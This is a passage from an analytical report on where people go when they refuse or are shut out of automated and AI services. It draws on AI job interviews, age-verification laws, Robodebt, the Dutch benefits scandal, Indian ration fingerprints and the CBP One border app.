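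The review's overall estimate is harder to use. The estimated odds of attending were 1.89 times as high with AI, which is lower than the review's separate estimates for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06). The studies also differed in whether they counted first examinations or follow-up visits to a specialist.

A randomised trial in Rwanda came closest to showing why uptake rises. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI in diabetic eye disease, reports that an AI judged 275 of 827 patients to need a specialist. About half were told at once, and the others were told only after a human had graded their images. In the first group, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Rahmati and colleagues thought the number of dropouts could have biased it. If the result holds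 up, patients were responding more to the speed of the answer than to the AI itself, and a human who answered as fast might do equally well.

### Job applicants who could choose

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes one of the few large experiments in which people with something real at stake could choose between a human and an AI. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, was hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI that spoke over the phone, or a choice between the two. The AI identified itself as an AI at the start of the call. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and decided whom to hire.

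Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI (82% of those who applied remotely and 69% of those who came to an office). Convenience is the most likely reason, since applicants could talk to the AI at any time, even right after receiving the invitation. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that applicants may have expected the AI to be fairer and its questions more standardised.

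The way the company asked may have led more applicants to choose the AI. If applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. The result also depends on a human making the final decision. Job seekers in Wang's American conjoint experiment strongly preferred a human decision, and every applicant here got one.

Applicants who had to talk to the AI mostly put up with it. About 22% of those given a choice preferred a human, but only 5% of applicants in AI interviews ended the call because they didn't want to speak to an AI. The 5% excludes anyone who never answered the phone, but the gap still suggests that a preference for humans is not a reliable forecast of refusals.

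Counting everybody assigned to each group, including those who hung up, 9.7% of applicants in the AI group received a job offer, compared with 8.7% in the human group. The AI group was also more likely to start the job (6.6% compared with 5.6%) and to be there a month later (5.4% compared with 4.6%). This was despite the 5% who refused and another 7% of interviews in which the AI had technical problems. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) still find 12% more job offers and report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

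Nobody tracked the applicants who hung up. But people in this labour market often apply to several recruitment companies at once, so many of those applicants probably had another regulated way to seek the same kind of job. That makes L smaller than it would be for a patient with only one clinic nearby. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the recruitment company after the study ended.

Applicants sometimes drop out when a job application includes an AI interview. *Better Together* (2025) studied real job openings where all 4,323 applicants received an invitation to an AI interview, and only 1,108 (26%) completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, while the interviews in the Philippines took 10 to 20. No comparison group had a human interview as long as the AI one, so the dropouts may have objected to the time more than to the AI.

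The applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on tests of language and reasoning than those who chose a human. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37. This doesn't fit well with Castelo's finding that weaker loan applicants are less receptive to algorithmic evaluation, though an algorithm might make the final decision on a loan, whereas a human made it here. Weaker applicants may have been more comfortable talking to a machine they didn't expect to judge them.

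That pattern creates a problem for anyone who offers a choice between AI and a human. In a second paper, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens when an employer uses applicants' choice of interviewer to judge them. Applicants gain from having a choice if the employer ignores which interviewer they pick. If the employer takes it into account, strong applicants gain but weak ones end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Applicants who understand this may choose the interviewer that makes them look better, regardless of which they prefer, and the weaker ones still lose. A lender or insurer that recorded who asked for a human could create the same problem, and people who feared that asking would count against them might not apply.

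## Natural experiments that track where people go

Few services that introduced AI recorded where the people who refused it went. Much better records exist for pornography sites that had to start checking visitors' ages, because several companies measure web traffic and visitors can easily switch to sites that ignore the law. Some of the age checks use AI.

In January 2023 Louisiana became the first US state to require age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is pornographic, and 24 other states have followed. Visitors can usually prove their age with a government ID, a credit card or software that estimates age from a face. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone in nearly all of these states instead of checking them. The next largest, XVideos and XNXX, whose owner is based in the Czech Republic, became the unregulated alternative because they carried on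 without checks.

### What people searched for

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to measure the effect of age-verification laws. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. A VPN (virtual private network) sends a person's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so someone in Texas can reach a website that blocks Texas visitors by appearing to be in Colorado.

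Searches change for many reasons, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without the laws. They used synthetic controls, which combine data from states without such a law to approximate a state that has one. Suppose that for a year before its law, Louisiana's searches for Pornhub closely followed a blend of 60% of one state's searches and 40% of another's. After the law, the blend serves as an estimate of how much Louisianans would have searched for Pornhub without it, and the gap between that estimate and their actual searches is the estimated effect. Because states acted on different dates, Lang and colleagues used a more general version of the method, which estimates the trends shared by states without laws and how strongly each of the other states follows them.

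*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that before the laws, the estimates for Pornhub differed from the real figures by an average of 0.7 points on Google's 100-point scale. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, then varied choices such as the start date and the comparison states. About 3,200 alternative estimates were consistent with their predictions.

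Based on these figures, Pornhub seems to have lost half its users to XVideos. In the earlier version, Lang and colleagues concluded that people adapt mainly by moving to sites without age checks.

### What people did

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) analyses logs of the sites people visited on 554,866 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. The logs come from software that the research company Comscore rewards people for installing, which records visits even when the person uses a VPN. Comscore also knows roughly where each panellist lives, so the data still count Texans as Texans when a VPN makes them appear to be in Colorado.

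The economists compared the change in weekly minutes on adult sites in states that had just lost Pornhub with the change over the same weeks in states that still had it. They started 16 weeks before each block and stopped eight weeks after it. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, they estimate that:

- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there
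- 30 continued on restricted sites, which they attribute to VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones
- 10 ended.

The table shows average minutes per device per week, derived from their estimates. The averages are low because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.

| Sites | Before the block | One to two months after |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| Other sites that restricted access | 0.99 | 0.77 |
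| Sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 2.78 |
| All 25 sites | 4.68 | 4.19 |

Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the 51% fall in searches, but the two studies differ on where users went. In the study that measured time, only about a fifth of the time people had spent on restricted sites moved to unrestricted ones. Another fifth was no longer spent on either, and the rest stayed on restricted sites.

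The search figures made the move look larger partly because Google scores each term against its own peak. A 48% rise in searches for XVideos can't be compared directly with a 51% fall in searches for Pornhub, because the two percentages start from different numbers of searches. In the browsing records, time on XVideos rose by about 33%. Searches also understate VPN use, because someone may search for a VPN once and then use it every week. Consistent with this, Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, which is critical of the laws, found that searches for VPNs jumped by about 47% in the week of a block and returned to near normal after some 20 weeks.

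The browsing records also show that time spent on unrestricted sites before the blocks was already more than four-fifths of the time spent there afterward. An analyst who looked only at XVideos after the law and attributed all its visitors to the law would make the same mistake as one who counted every customer of an antibiotics stall as a patient displaced by a chatbot.

Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 other adult sites and found no meaningful movement to any outside the top 25. Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX. Ford warns that people searching for alternatives may come across more extreme material, and he found a lasting rise of about 25% in searches for "free porn". But the browsing data suggest that most people who left Pornhub for another site chose a well-known one.

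### How much of the 30 hours was really VPN use

Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use by counting all the time still spent on restricted sites, including any by people who had passed an age check. They think this legitimate use was negligible because Pornhub, which had accounted for the vast majority of time on restricted sites, had shut completely.

By their own figures, Pornhub accounted for only 59% of that time. After the block, Pornhub kept 46% of its minutes, while the other restricted sites kept 78%, and some of those sites admitted visitors who passed a check. The economists classified sites partly by testing them in May 2026, well after their data ended, so a few may not yet have restricted access during the period studied.

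About 14 of the 30 hours were on Pornhub, where a VPN is the most likely explanation in every state except Louisiana. Some of the other 16 may have come from people who accepted the check or never faced one. VPN use probably accounts for between 14 and 30 hours in every 100, more than the 10 that moved.

VPN users don't fit neatly into the idea that people who refuse a service end up with a person, another licensed provider, an unregulated provider or nobody, because they still use the regulated service and avoid only the check. A clinic patient would be doing the same if she told the chatbot whatever made it pass her to a nurse. Avoiding the check can carry its own risks, since some free VPN apps contain malicious software.

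### What the American evidence leaves out

Most of these people had no chance to refuse an age check, because Pornhub blocked their whole state. That is more like a clinic closing than a clinic replacing its nurse with a chatbot. Louisiana is the exception, because Pornhub stayed open there to people who proved their age through an outside service. Lang and colleagues found that searches for Pornhub fell in Louisiana much as they did elsewhere. If visits followed searches, the option of an age check put off about as many people as a full block. But Louisiana is only one state, and few of its residents had to show their face to an algorithm.

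The hours are also hard to convert into a refusal rate, because the break-even rate concerns people. Among devices that visited any adult site, the heaviest-using third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds, so ten hours in every 100 could come from a few heavy users or from many occasional ones.

The panel also contained no children, whom the laws are meant to protect, and it missed private browsing. Computers made up 87% of its devices, although most pornography viewing happens on phones. These gaps probably affect the estimate of total viewing more than the comparison between states.

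### Britain, where the check is often an AI

Britain's Online Safety Act has required most pornography sites to check ages since 25 July 2025. The main method is facial age estimation, in which AI software guesses a person's age from a live image. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, reported in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that this method made up 68% of completed checks on 19 pornography services.

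Pornhub's traffic fell immediately, from 3.6 million visitors on 24 July to 1.9 million on 8 August, according to Similarweb figures in Biometric Update's *Online Safety Act irks UK porn users, US State Department*. XVideos, which American users had turned to for its lack of checks, also lost 47% of its visitors. By June 2026 all ten of the most popular sites in Britain had age checks, so users could no longer avoid them by simply switching to an equally large site.

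Ofcom estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Movement between those sites can't explain a fall in their total. The remaining explanations are that some people gave up or watched less, some used VPNs, and the checks kept some children out. The visitor figures miss anyone who switched on a VPN before browsing, and daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. There is no way to tell how many of the extra million users wanted a VPN to view pornography.

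In *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), a poll by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of respondents said they had cut down on pornography. That is a far larger share than the one in ten hours of viewing that ended in the United States, though people may exaggerate a change they think the pollster will approve of. Among pornography users, 45% had visited sites that didn't comply with the law, and 39% of those had watched something on them that made them uncomfortable. The charity reports no equivalent figure for sites that do comply, so the poll can't show that moving to noncompliant sites made things worse.

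Some visitors moved to unchecked sites. Ofcom followed 17 services that never introduced checks and found that ten gained visitors. One went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Overall traffic to the 17 services stayed broadly stable, while traffic to services with checks fell sharply.

The move may be slow. Ofcom reports that the number of checked sites among the 100 most popular has steadily declined since January 2026, because unchecked sites have risen in the rankings. The American browsing study stopped eight weeks after each block, so it couldn't have detected such a gradual change. A clinic that counted departures for only two months after introducing a chatbot might also stop too early.

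A visitor who ends up on an unchecked site may have been rejected by the AI rather than refused to use it. Across 32 pornography, social media and dating services, an average of 58% of people who completed a check passed as adults. Many of the rest were presumably children, but some were probably adults who looked young, since most of the pornography services sent anyone near the age limit to a second check. Many services offered no appeal, and an adult who is wrongly rejected with no person to turn to has as much reason to leave as one who won't show their face.

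### What people were refusing

Ofcom's surveys suggest that the visitors who left were mostly protecting their identity, and that they minded AI checks less than other kinds. People were more comfortable with methods that estimate age, from a face or an email address, than with proof such as a credit card, which about eight in ten disliked. When one provider offered five methods, none of them a face scan, more than half of its users chose an estimate based on their email address.

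Some former users said they had permanently stopped visiting pornography sites because they worried about proving their age. Of these, 76% didn't want to share personal information on such sites, and 71% didn't trust the companies that check ages. Many would presumably object just as much to a human clerk inspecting their passport.

An American experiment suggests that promises about data do little to persuade people to complete age checks. Cranor, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification*, used online advertisements to recruit 1,635 people for a study of R-rated romantic media. They then unexpectedly asked participants to prove their age to "AgeGuardian", a fictitious company. The researchers randomly assigned the method, which ranged from ticking a box to AI age estimation to uploading a government ID. About 75% of those asked for an ID didn't complete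 the check. Telling people that AgeGuardian would use their data only for the check, or would delete it afterwards, made no significant difference. Participants commonly felt uncomfortable with every method except the tick box, including AI age estimation.

Few of them had much to lose by leaving, so 75% is a poor guide to how many patients would refuse an AI at a clinic. Their motive may be more relevant to clinics, since the New York patients who were wary of AI scribes also worried most about who would get their data. A human alternative that collected and shared just as much data would probably win back few people with that concern.

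### Following individual children

Ofcom's study of 8 to 14-year-olds comes closest to tracking where individual people go. The children agreed to have their phones, tablets and computers monitored for a month. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks. Most visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that many children met a barrier and left.

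The others found sites that did not check ages. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub before the law and visited 25 different sites after it. Another spent 25 minutes switching between Google and 15 sites, some with age checks and some without, and settled on one without. Search engines made these sites easier to find. In May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors.

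Only five children visited pornography sites both before and after the law, so their records are closer to case histories than to a measurement. The law is also intended to exclude them, which makes them unlike patients whom a clinic hopes to keep. Still, their records show a sequence that traffic totals can't. Some people who meet a barrier try one provider after another until one lets them in, without comparing the providers' safety.

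### Banned communities that moved

Online communities have also moved to places with fewer rules. In 2021 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published a study of two communities that Reddit had banned, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners. Both set up their own websites. The researchers compared activity before and after each move, including the number of posts, active users and newcomers, and used software to look for signs of hostility and extreme views in posts.

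Posts, active users and newcomers fell in both communities, which suggests that many members didn't think the new site was worth the trouble. But signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters.

If people who refuse AI followed a similar pattern, a small share would reach the unregulated alternative, and L would be high for those who did. The most committed refusers would gather in one place and might encourage each other to stay away from licensed care. However, the Reddit users were expelled and hadn't refused a service. The harm also fell partly on others, whereas a patient who goes to an untrained healer mainly endangers herself.

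### Staying away from places that keep records

The sociologist Sarah Brayne looked for people who avoid institutions for fear of being recorded. In a 2014 article, she used two American surveys that had followed young people into adulthood, with 15,170 and 8,984 respondents. She compared respondents who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned with those who had not.

People with criminal justice contact were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, all of which keep formal records, but no less likely to take part in religious or volunteer groups, which mostly don't. Brayne called this pattern "system avoidance". General isolation or a chaotic life ought to have reduced both kinds of involvement.

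Avoiding institutions that keep records is similar to refusing AI for fear of what happens to the data. If people stay away from a hospital because it keeps a paper file, an AI that records the conversation could plausibly put off more of them. But the study involved no AI and no change in any service, so it can't show that a new technology would drive people away. Brayne compared different people, so unmeasured differences between them may explain part of the gap. Her surveys also didn't record where people went instead for treatment or money, and some of them went without.

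The result also complicates the group test, in which a clinic repeats the break-even calculation for one community. People who already avoid the clinic aren't among its patients, so they aren't counted as refusers. If an AI drove them further away, the measured refusal rate wouldn't change.

### Driving instead of flying

Economists who studied child seats on planes had to guess how many families would switch to driving. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans switched from flying to driving, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated how many died as a result.

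Gigerenzer compared traffic in the year after the September 11 attacks with earlier years. Americans flew less and drove more on interstate highways. In each of those 12 months, the number of fatal crashes was above its average for the previous five years. He attributed about 1,500 extra road deaths to people avoiding planes, roughly six times the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked flights.

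Here the third and fourth links both show up in national statistics, which no study of an AI service has achieved. But nobody tracked individual passengers to see whether those who gave up a flight drove instead. Some of the extra deaths may have had other causes, such as stress or drinking, and some people drove because airport security had made short flights slower. Driving is also an ordinary, legal alternative, since drivers need a licence and cars must meet safety standards. The harm came from driving being much more dangerous per mile than flying.

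The fear of flying after the September 11 attacks is a plausible model for what might follow a widely reported death caused by an AI doctor. People would hear about that death, but a rise in deaths among those who stopped using AI doctors would be spread across many places and would not make headlines.

The excess on the roads lasted about a year. In the hypothetical clinic that hid its chatbot, patients who left after finding out never came back, which made hiding it more dangerous than disclosing it unless the secret lasted more than seven years. If they returned after a year, as many flyers did, hiding it would do less harm than that calculation suggests. But the flyers were afraid of hijackers, and the airlines hadn't deceived them, so patients whose clinic had lied to them might stay away longer.

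## Case histories of imposed automation

Web traffic and road deaths show that people switched to alternatives, but not why. Case histories of services that governments or companies automated, often without consulting anyone, come closer to explaining individual choices.

In May 2023 the US government began expecting most asylum seekers at the Mexican border to book an appointment through a phone app, CBP One, before coming to an official crossing. According to Human Rights Watch's *We Couldn't Wait*, Valeria Wheeler, who runs a migrant shelter in Eagle Pass, Texas, saw people still wading across the Rio Grande. She at first thought they were refusing to follow the new rule, but then realised they had no other choice.

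Wheeler had mistaken exclusion for refusal. Excluded people would have used the machine but couldn't, because of how it worked or the rules around it, while people who refuse could have used it and chose not to. Both groups are missing from the service's records, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A promise to delete photographs might reassure someone who distrusts the government, but it won't help someone who can't read the screen. A better translation might help the second person but won't reassure the first. A person at a counter helps both, as long as she sees anyone who asks.

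The break-even calculation has to count both the patients who refuse the chatbot and those who can't make it understand them. Suppose each group is 3% of the invented clinic's patients, and all of them go to the untrained healer. Either group alone is below the 5% break-even rate, but together they raise serious harms by 2 per 10,000. The clinic could fix this by winning back either group, and adding a language may be cheaper than changing people's minds.

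### Debts from a formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI, began in 2015 as a way to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied on income averaging, which spread a person's income for a whole year evenly over the fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the method was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

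The automation made this error on a large scale. By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips. They could phone the benefits agency, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters omitted the dedicated helpline's number.

People could not escape Robodebt by ignoring its letters. They could still end up with a debt, and the government used outside debt collectors, whose role the Royal Commission examined, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on income averaging.

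The Australian Greens' party page *Robodebt* puts the number of people affected at 453,000 and the net cost to the government at A$565 million. It also mentions media reports of suicides that people attributed at least partly to the scheme. The harm is well documented, since the Royal Commission considered 1,092 submissions and heard from 115 witnesses, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal," as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

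Where people found the money is much less clear. Some may have borrowed to repay debts they didn't owe, some perhaps from illegal lenders, but this is a guess. Robodebt also differs from the clinic example because the automated service was worse than what it replaced. G was negative, so the scheme would have done harm even if nobody had gone elsewhere.

### A risk score that officials could not explain

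In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority, which pays the benefit, began using a machine-learning model in 2013 to score how likely applications were to contain mistakes. The model learned from past cases, and Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how it counted not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but got no explanation of the scores.

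The Dutch tax authority stopped paying childcare benefit to many parents and demanded back the whole amount over errors as small as a missing signature. The affair affected tens of thousands of families, some of whom lost their homes. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

An official handled each file that the model selected, but this didn't protect the parents. The official had no way to question the score, and the repayment rules were harsh whoever applied them. Because an official was involved, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably have been of little use to the parents. Human investigators also targeted groups of parents without the model's help, so not all the harm can be attributed to the AI.

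Parents could avoid the system only by giving up the benefit, which for some would have meant losing paid childcare and perhaps a job. The affair is strong evidence that automation can push families into debt, but not that they turned to unlicensed childminders or lenders.

Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for flagging welfare applications for investigation. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw describes how the city tested the model for bias, adjusted it and ran a live pilot in 2023. In the pilot, the model showed new biases and did not clearly improve on human caseworkers, and the city dropped the project. A council that included benefits recipients had opposed it throughout. In Hirschman's terms, the recipients used voice because exit would have meant losing their income.

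### Fingerprints at ration shops

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through licensed ration shops. To stop dealers diverting the grain, the state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine checked against Aadhaar, the national biometric ID. The machines used pattern matching, which is older than the AI in most of the earlier examples, and only confirmed customers' identities.

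The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state to randomise which areas got the machines first, in a trial covering about 15 million beneficiaries. The fingerprint requirement alone didn't reduce corruption. It cut the value of benefits by about 10% for households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with the programme.

The state then used the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and subtracted that amount from the next delivery. Losses to corruption fell sharply, but customers also received less grain because dealers passed on part of the cut. The state abandoned the policy within months. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

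Researchers also disagree about how to describe the trial's results. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and colleagues called the trial team's summary misleading. In their view, the fingerprint requirement was "pain without gain", and the brief cuts to shops' deliveries didn't change that. The trial team defended its interpretation, but both sides agree that the system excluded people who were entitled to grain.

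These people came to the shop or would have come, and many had used it for years, so they were not refusing anything. A human dealer was there, but the machine was meant to control him, so letting him hand out grain at his discretion would have defeated its purpose. Offering a human alternative is difficult wherever the human is part of the problem. In later advice based on over a decade of research, Muralidharan and colleagues put safeguards against exclusion first, including a fallback that works offline.

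A household turned away from a ration shop could buy grain at the market price, borrow it or eat less. The market is legal and its grain is probably no more dangerous than ration grain, so the harm came from poverty and hunger. In 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after her family lost its ration card. Activists blamed starvation and the failure to link the card to Aadhaar, while state officials blamed malaria. The trial provides a much better estimate of how many people the system shut out than the other cases do, because it had a randomised comparison group, but it didn't track whether those people went to other sellers.

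### An app at the border

Of these cases, only CBP One has good evidence that people paid unregulated providers because of the automation. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) opened the app to individual asylum seekers in January 2023. They registered, photographed themselves and requested an appointment each day until they got one. The app allocated appointments partly by lottery and partly by waiting time.

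Shelter workers told Human Rights Watch that they had to shine bright lights on people with darker skin before the CBP One app would accept their photographs. Marketplace's *U.S. Border Protection app causes tech headaches for asylum seekers* describes an elderly Haitian woman, Maria, whose face the app couldn't separate from a dark background, even when she turned to a window. Human Rights Watch says the app used facial recognition to compare faces with identity documents. The Congressional Research Service's *CBP One Application* says that when someone submitted a photograph, the app checked only that it showed a live person, and that face recognition came later, at the crossing. A failure in either check could exclude someone, but each would need a different fix.

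The app also worked only in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, and people with questions had an email address but no phone number. A volunteer in Monterrey estimated that one in ten of the people he helped couldn't read. One shelter worker taught a man who couldn't read to request an appointment by memorising the order of the icons. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found, in *CBP Did Not Thoroughly Plan CBP One Risks and Opportunities Implement Improvements*, that CBP had not formally assessed the technological risks before expanding the app, and that early users met crashes and frequent error messages.

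Under official policy, officers would never turn anyone away from a crossing, and people could claim an exception if they proved that illiteracy, a language barrier or a technical fault had kept them off the app. But Human Rights Watch saw officers turn back people without appointments, and Mexican guards often stopped them before they reached an officer. In one case, CBP had agreed to admit a man with third-degree burns, but the guards in Piedras Negras delayed him for hours because he had no appointment.

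The exception also covered only people who were unable to use the app. Biometric Update noted that the app needed access to a phone's location, and that people fleeing a government may not want any government to locate them. Someone who refused to use the app for that reason, much as people with criminal records seem to avoid hospitals and banks that keep files, wouldn't have qualified. No data show how many people refused it for that reason.

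Better software would have solved only part of the problem. From June 2023 the agency offered 1,450 appointments a day, enough for only about one in five of the roughly 7,240 people who arrived at the border on an average day between May 2023 and January 2024. The others had to wait, cross unlawfully or give up because of a quota that people had set.

### Paying somebody to use the app

Some people who couldn't use the app, or couldn't wait for it, paid others for help. For *The U.S. Accidentally Set Up This Secret Scammer's Paradise*, The Daily Beast interviewed migrants in Ciudad Juárez and a smuggler who worked for a drug cartel. One of the migrants, Carlos Navarro from Venezuela, paid a man to set up his account because he didn't know much about technology. The man promised an appointment within two days and disappeared, and more than two weeks later Navarro still had none. The smuggler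 said that business had been poor when migrants were turning themselves in to the Border Patrol, and that the app had revived it. Truthout's *Dysfunctional Migration App Is Making Migrants to US Vulnerable to Kidnapping* (2023) includes similar accounts from people who work with migrants.

| What people paid for | Price | What they got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration at a cyber café | 50 to 200 pesos | A registration that wasn't valid | Truthout |
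| A phone with internet service | $50 | A phone that stopped working on the second day | The Daily Beast |
| A "family package" of phone, internet and help with an account | $100 to $500 | Varied, and some sellers vanished | The Daily Beast |
| Somebody to make the appointment | Up to $20,000 | Often nothing | Truthout, citing the refugee charity HIAS |

A false registration could be worse than none. The director of a shelter in Tlaxcala told Truthout that people travelled north believing they had an appointment, and that Mexican officials often deported them when it turned out they had none.

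These customers were paying for a way into the regulated service, not leaving it for a rival, much like people who used a VPN to reach Pornhub. Counting everyone who registered would therefore include them among the app's satisfied users. The inspector general found signs of manipulation in the registrations. At least ten people had made hundreds of registrations each, and some US destination addresses appeared hundreds of times, according to FedScoop's *CBP could have better prepared for tech challenges with app, watchdog says*. Paid fixers could explain the repeated addresses, but so could many people listing the same well-known charity.

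Others paid for protection or under threat. A woman told the Associated Press that Mexican officials held her family for hours the day before their appointment and released them when they paid. According to Reuters (2023), the US stopped offering appointments at Laredo, Texas, in June 2023 after reports that migrants faced extortion across the border, though officials gave no reason. The evidence is weaker that cartels sold VPN access so that people could book from outside the permitted area. Washington Examiner's *Mexican cartels exploit US government's CBP One app* reported this, but a Department of Homeland Security official replied that the app used a phone's location, which a VPN doesn't change.

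Cases like Navarro's prove that some people go from an automated service to a paid fixer, and they show how it happens, but not how many people do it. Reporters sought out people whom scammers had cheated. Human Rights Watch interviewed 128 asylum seekers, mostly in Mexican border cities and shelters, where people who got an appointment quickly were less likely to be. Human Rights Watch's claim that the system made people more likely to hire smugglers is plausible, but it has no count to support it. The department claimed that the app was "cutting out unscrupulous smugglers", and AP's report gives no count for that either.

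Before CBP One, Mexican officials, shelter workers and migrants kept paper waiting lists, and some list keepers demanded money to add a name. Some of the extortion under the app would therefore have happened anyway.

The best measurement of displacement at this border covers legal routes in general. The economist Michael Clemens found that a 10% rise in lawful crossings reduces unlawful ones by about 3% after about ten months (an elasticity of −0.3). If the effect works in reverse, restricting the legal route pushes some people towards the illegal one, as the smuggler described. But the effect explains only about 9% of the variation in unlawful crossings, and the estimate doesn't separate people who couldn't use the app from people who never got an appointment.

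In January 2025 the new administration stopped using the app for asylum seekers and cancelled about 30,000 appointments, according to the American Immigration Council's *CBP One* (2025). Some of the people who lost appointments had waited for months and done everything the government asked. The Congressional Research Service reports that the app later gained a feature that lets people tell the government they are leaving the United States, with a $1,000 payment once officials confirm that they have gone. These changes suggest that asylum seekers had some reason to worry about what else the government might do with the app.

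### What benefits applicants want from an AI

All the public systems above judged, identified or scheduled people. An AI assistant that explains the rules might reduce wrongful rejections and the need for fixers. Jo, Zhang and colleagues tested how people might respond to one in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025). They interviewed ten Americans who had applied for food benefits and been rejected at least once. Each participant read a simulated rejection letter and questioned an assistant that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a state policy manual.

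The existing human service had already led some applicants to postpone or abandon applications. They described spending hours in phone queues and waiting days or weeks for email replies. Several liked the idea of asking a machine as many questions as they wanted without feeling like a nuisance. One saw no real advantage to talking to a human about routine facts such as income and address, but wanted a person for the interview, where individual circumstances matter. Others feared that an AI would apply the rules more strictly and deny more people.

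Participants' trust didn't closely follow their experience. One said a caseworker had lied about their income in their file, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers. Another regularly emailed personal details to caseworkers but would hesitate to give the chatbot a case number. Five of the ten accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them, which could be as harmful as refusal if the answers were wrong.

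None of the study's ten participants refused a real service, and the sample is too small to show how common their views are. The researchers recruited them from a Reddit forum about food benefits, and nine of the ten had a degree, so they were probably better at finding help online than most applicants. The forum is also an unregulated source of advice, though relying on it is less dangerous than hiring a smuggler in Ciudad Juárez.

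### A company that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Customers could still ask for a person.

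In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again and said customers should always be able to reach one, but it kept the AI for most chats.

Klarna's case doesn't prove that customers reject AI, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Its announcements don't show how many people closed their accounts, and the company could have changed course because of complaints from customers who stayed. Anyone who did leave could use a rival instalment lender, a credit card or their savings. There's no evidence that any of them turned to an illegal lender, though some might have. Someone who gives up on a chatbot about a late refund has much less reason to do that than someone whose benefits have stopped.

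## How harmful the alternatives are

Nobody has followed people from an AI service they refused to the provider they chose instead, but researchers have measured how people fare with unlicensed healers and very expensive lenders they chose for other reasons. These results give rough estimates of L, the added harm per refuser, to replace the invented value in the clinic example. The best data are on cancer, because hospitals record both treatments and deaths.

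### Treating a curable cancer with alternative medicine alone

Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale searched the National Cancer Database, which collects records from more than 1,500 American hospitals, for patients with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death*, 281 of 1.68 million such patients, or about one in 6,000, refused conventional treatment and chose alternative medicine. The database defines alternative medicine as unproven treatment from non-medical personnel. It doesn't record which treatment each patient chose, so the group could include people who took herbs, changed their diet or paid for infusions.

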